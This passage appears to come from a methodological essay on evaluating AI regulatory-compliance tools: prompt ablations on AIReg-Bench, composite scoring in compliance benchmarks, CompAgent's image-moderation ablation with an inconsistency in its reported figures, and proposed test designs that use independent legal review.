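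average error = (points too high + points too low) ÷ 120

| Version | Agreement with experts | Average over-rating | Points too high, all excerpts | Points too low, all excerpts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard prompt | 0.775 | 0.458 | 61 | 6 |
| No instruction about tone | 0.759 | 0.492 | 64 | 5 |
| Harsh prompt | 0.722 | 0.125 | 46 | 31 |
| Text of the law withheld | 0.654 | 0.583 | 78 | 8 |

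Agreement here is a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The harsh prompt nearly eliminated the average over-rating but made agreement worse. It reduced excessive leniency by 15 points and increased excessive strictness by 25 points (last two columns), so there were more errors in total, but they largely cancelled out in the average.

Which prompt is better depends on which error does more harm. Rating a system too high can hide a violation, while rating it too low sends a lawyer to investigate a sound system. If harm in each direction is proportional to the size of the error, the harsh prompt is better when a point of leniency does more than 25 ÷ 15, or about 1.7, times as much harm as a point of strictness. A bank that fears fines might accept that ratio, but it should choose the ratio before it sees the results.

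*AIReg-Bench* reports four measures and discloses that the harsh prompt reduced the bias but worsened the other three. One of those three, a rank correlation, fell from 0.842 to 0.791. Subtracting the same amount from every score would leave the ranking unchanged, so the prompt probably did more than make the model uniformly stricter. A bank that wants a stricter tool could instead keep the standard prompt and require a higher score before treating a system as compliant.

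The result may also not hold for another model. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which agreed most closely with the experts, already rated excerpts 0.225 points too low on average. A harsher prompt would probably increase that error.

*RIDAR* (2026), which describes a checker for misconduct by AI research agents, provides a more informative test of strictness. A stronger language model found a larger share of violations but with lower precision, and might only have been readier to report them. A single pair of scores could not rule this out, so *RIDAR* varied how many extra candidate violations the checker kept. As it kept more, the share found rose from 38.9% to 83.3%, while precision fell only from 93.2% to 87.1%. Most of the extra reports were therefore correct, which supports the claim that the stronger model detects more.

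Combining several measures into one number doesn't resolve such conflicts. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) tests assistants that answer questions about the AI Act. Its overall score is the geometric mean of eight measures, including correctness, conciseness and speed. The speed score falls by one point per second, so an assistant that always takes more than 100 seconds gets zero for speed and therefore zero overall.

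Suppose an assistant's overall score is the geometric mean of eight measures, so a zero on any one of them makes the overall score zero. Removing a legal search step lowers both correctness scores from 95 to 60, raises the speed score from 0 to 80, and leaves the other five measures at 90. The overall score rises from 0 to 80, so the search step looks useless. Virgolin and colleagues defend this scoring rule by arguing that one serious failure can make a system unusable, and they also report the eight measures separately. The rule makes sense for a chatbot whose users are waiting, but not for a yearly compliance review.

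Weights cause a similar problem in *EmbodiedGovBench* (2026), a proposed benchmark for the governance of robots and similar systems. Its overall score has 22 adjustable weights, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no data for setting them. They recommend reporting each dimension separately, recalculating the ranking under at least three sets of weights, and noting any reversals. Evaluators can run the same check on an ablation. If a module matters only under the developer's preferred weights, the result is weak evidence of the module's value.

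### Removing a law that the model may know

Withholding the text of the law lowered GPT-4o's agreement with the experts from 0.775 to 0.654, which is still slightly above the 0.624 that o3 mini achieved with the text.

The result is evidence that access to the law's text helps GPT-4o judge compliance. It doesn't show how well GPT-4o would do without knowing the law, because the model may remember it from training, and drafts of the Act had been public since 2021. The shortened prompt also still gave the number of the relevant article, and each excerpt was meant to begin with that number. In the published example, the headings follow the legislation closely, as one of the experts remarked.

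The model could also have produced the remaining agreement without applying remembered law, because an excerpt that admits to gaps in its data or incomplete safeguards sounds non-compliant even to a reader who knows nothing about the Act. Sadhu and colleagues found that word counts alone do well on this benchmark, which makes that explanation more plausible. The ablation therefore measures what the text adds to whatever the model can get from memory, headings and tone.

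A better test would change the law instead of removing it. Suppose an excerpt says that a system keeps its logs for one year. The tester could give the model two invented versions of the rule, one requiring six months and the other two years. The system complies with the first but not the second, so a model that applies the supplied text will change its verdict, while one that relies on memory or tone will not. The tester could then remove the rule from these cases and measure how much worse the model does. Because the rules are invented, the model can't fill in the missing text from memory.

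Such cases would test whether a model can follow a written rule, but not the harder legal skill of deciding what a vague requirement, such as adequate human oversight, means for a particular system. Testing that skill still requires experts and a way to handle their disagreements.

### A tool that describes the picture

Ghosh and colleagues' system, CompAgent, decides whether images break a content policy. A planning agent chooses from a set of tools, such as object detectors and specialised safety models. A second agent then gives a verdict based on the image, the policy and the tools' output. On 1,290 images from the LlavaGuard dataset, the full system had an F1 score of 0.93 for unsafe images. The same language model without tools scored 0.61.

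| Tools removed | F1 score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.93 |
| Safe-CLIP, a safety model | 0.78 |
| ICM Assistant, a safety model | 0.75 |
| Detectors for objects, faces and text, and general content moderation | 0.71 |
| Image summaries | 0.68 |
| LlavaGuard, a safety model developed with the dataset | 0.67 |

The image summary describes the scene in general terms and contains no compliance judgement. Removing it lowered performance by 25 points, nearly as much as removing the best specialised safety model. Without the summary, the second agent may understand the picture less well, even though it can also look at the picture itself, or the planning agent may choose worse tools. Every run of the full system began with a summary, and Ghosh and colleagues note that the planner can be a model that reads only text. The 25-point loss could therefore occur even if the system's ability to apply the policy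 hadn't changed.

Ghosh and colleagues reasonably interpret the loss as evidence that high-level understanding of the content is important. Treating it as a measure of compliance judgement would go further than they do. They also acknowledge that the large effect of removing LlavaGuard is partly expected on LlavaGuard's own dataset.

Without image summaries, CompAgent scored 0.68, even though it still had access to LlavaGuard, which scored 0.91 on its own. Copying LlavaGuard's verdict would have given a far better result. Removing the summaries may therefore have disrupted the agent's procedure in a way that has little to do with the information they contain. Replacing them with short captions from another model would help separate this disruption from the effect of losing the information.

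The published figures are also inconsistent. The dataset contains 532 unsafe images. Without summaries, the system found 73% of them, or 388, and missed 144. Its precision was 64%, so it also wrongly flagged about 218 safe images. That makes 362 errors in 1,290 images, an accuracy of 72%, but the table lists 86%.

The three figures may disagree because the ablation used a different sample. They would agree if about 21% of the images were unsafe instead of 41%, because precision falls when violations are rarer. On the original mix of images, the same rates of missed violations and false alarms would give an F1 score of about 0.78, and removing summaries would lower the score by 15 points instead of 25. A reporting error is just as possible. Publishing the four counts for each version (correct flags, false flags, misses and correct passes) would settle the question.

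The LlavaGuard dataset allows a better test of compliance judgement because it includes several versions of the policy, and the correct label for some images changes between versions. The full system classified 94.0% of these policy-sensitive images correctly, about the same as LlavaGuard's 93.4%. Ghosh and colleagues don't report this figure for the reduced versions of the system.

A tester could run each version of the system on such an image under two policies with opposite answers, and count a version as correct only if both verdicts are right. The image is the same both times, so recognising what is in it isn't enough to pass. The tester could then repeat the comparison, this time giving the second agent an accurate human-written description. If this closes the gap between the full system and the version without summaries, the summaries were mainly helping the system understand the image.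 If the gap remains, they also affect how the system applies the policy.

### From a score to legal compliance

Even a perfect ablation measures only how much a tool's agreement with an answer key changes. Bajaj and Khetan report 91.8% accuracy on compliance with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law. They describe their datasets as records of bugs, tests and code, but don't say who decided whether a script complied with the law, so the figure could measure agreement with a lawyer or with a list of rules they wrote.

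An answer key can also go out of date. Virgolin and colleagues based their questions on the law as of 1 May 2026, and the EU amended the AI Act in July. An assistant that gives August 2026 as the start of the main high-risk obligations would match the law of 1 May but be wrong today. Removing a component that looks up recent amendments might even raise the assistant's score. Virgolin and colleagues state the date clearly, but it would be a mistake to use the score as evidence about current law.

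Many compliance tools also judge a description of a system rather than the system itself. Tao and colleagues studied 12 public checkers for the AI Act and found that none checked whether a user's answers were complete and consistent before reaching a conclusion. A user can therefore get a favourable result by leaving something out, by mistake or on purpose. One checker treated every use of real-time biometric identification as prohibited, although the ban concerns law enforcement, so a user with a lawful system had to give an inaccurate answer to continue. Two other tools produced compliance scores without always making clear what the numbers were based on. Tao and colleagues warn that such tools may create a false sense of compliance. An ablation can't reveal false or missing information in the descriptions if every version of the tool receives the same ones.

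Testing a score against outside evidence is better if the evidence is independent. *Computable Gap Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Governance in Children's Centres* (2026) compares its governance scores with passages about auditing and accountability in three external documents, including the AI Act. But it matches those passages to its ten requirements using the same keywords that define the requirements in its own analysis, so some agreement could come from the shared vocabulary. The paper also suggests stronger evidence: published audit findings, reports of privacy or security incidents, and regulators' penalties.

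These outcomes have weaknesses too. Regulators investigate only some companies, so a system that nobody has fined may still break the law, and penalties may arrive years after the tool's verdict. A more practical test for the bank would be to have lawyers examine a random sample of its AI systems, with access to the systems and their staff but not to the tool's verdicts. The bank could then check whether removing a component makes the tool miss problems the lawyers found.

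### Designs that answer each difficulty

| Difficulty | Design |
|---|---|
| Circular scores | Measure the outcome without the tool's own score, for example by running each test script on faulty and repaired software. If a removed module had a weight, rescale the others. |
| Missing rows | Publish a row for every planned version, including those that failed. |
| Redundant parts | Test combinations of parts, including each part alone, as well as single removals. |
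| Disagreeing measures | Choose the main measure and the relative cost of each kind of error in advance. Publish the underlying counts, and repeat the comparison at several levels of strictness. |
| Contested labels | Repeat the comparison with each expert left out, and report separately the cases on which the experts agree. |
| The gap between a tool's score and legal compliance | Compare the tool's verdicts with independent legal reviews of the actual systems, and update the answer key when the law changes. |
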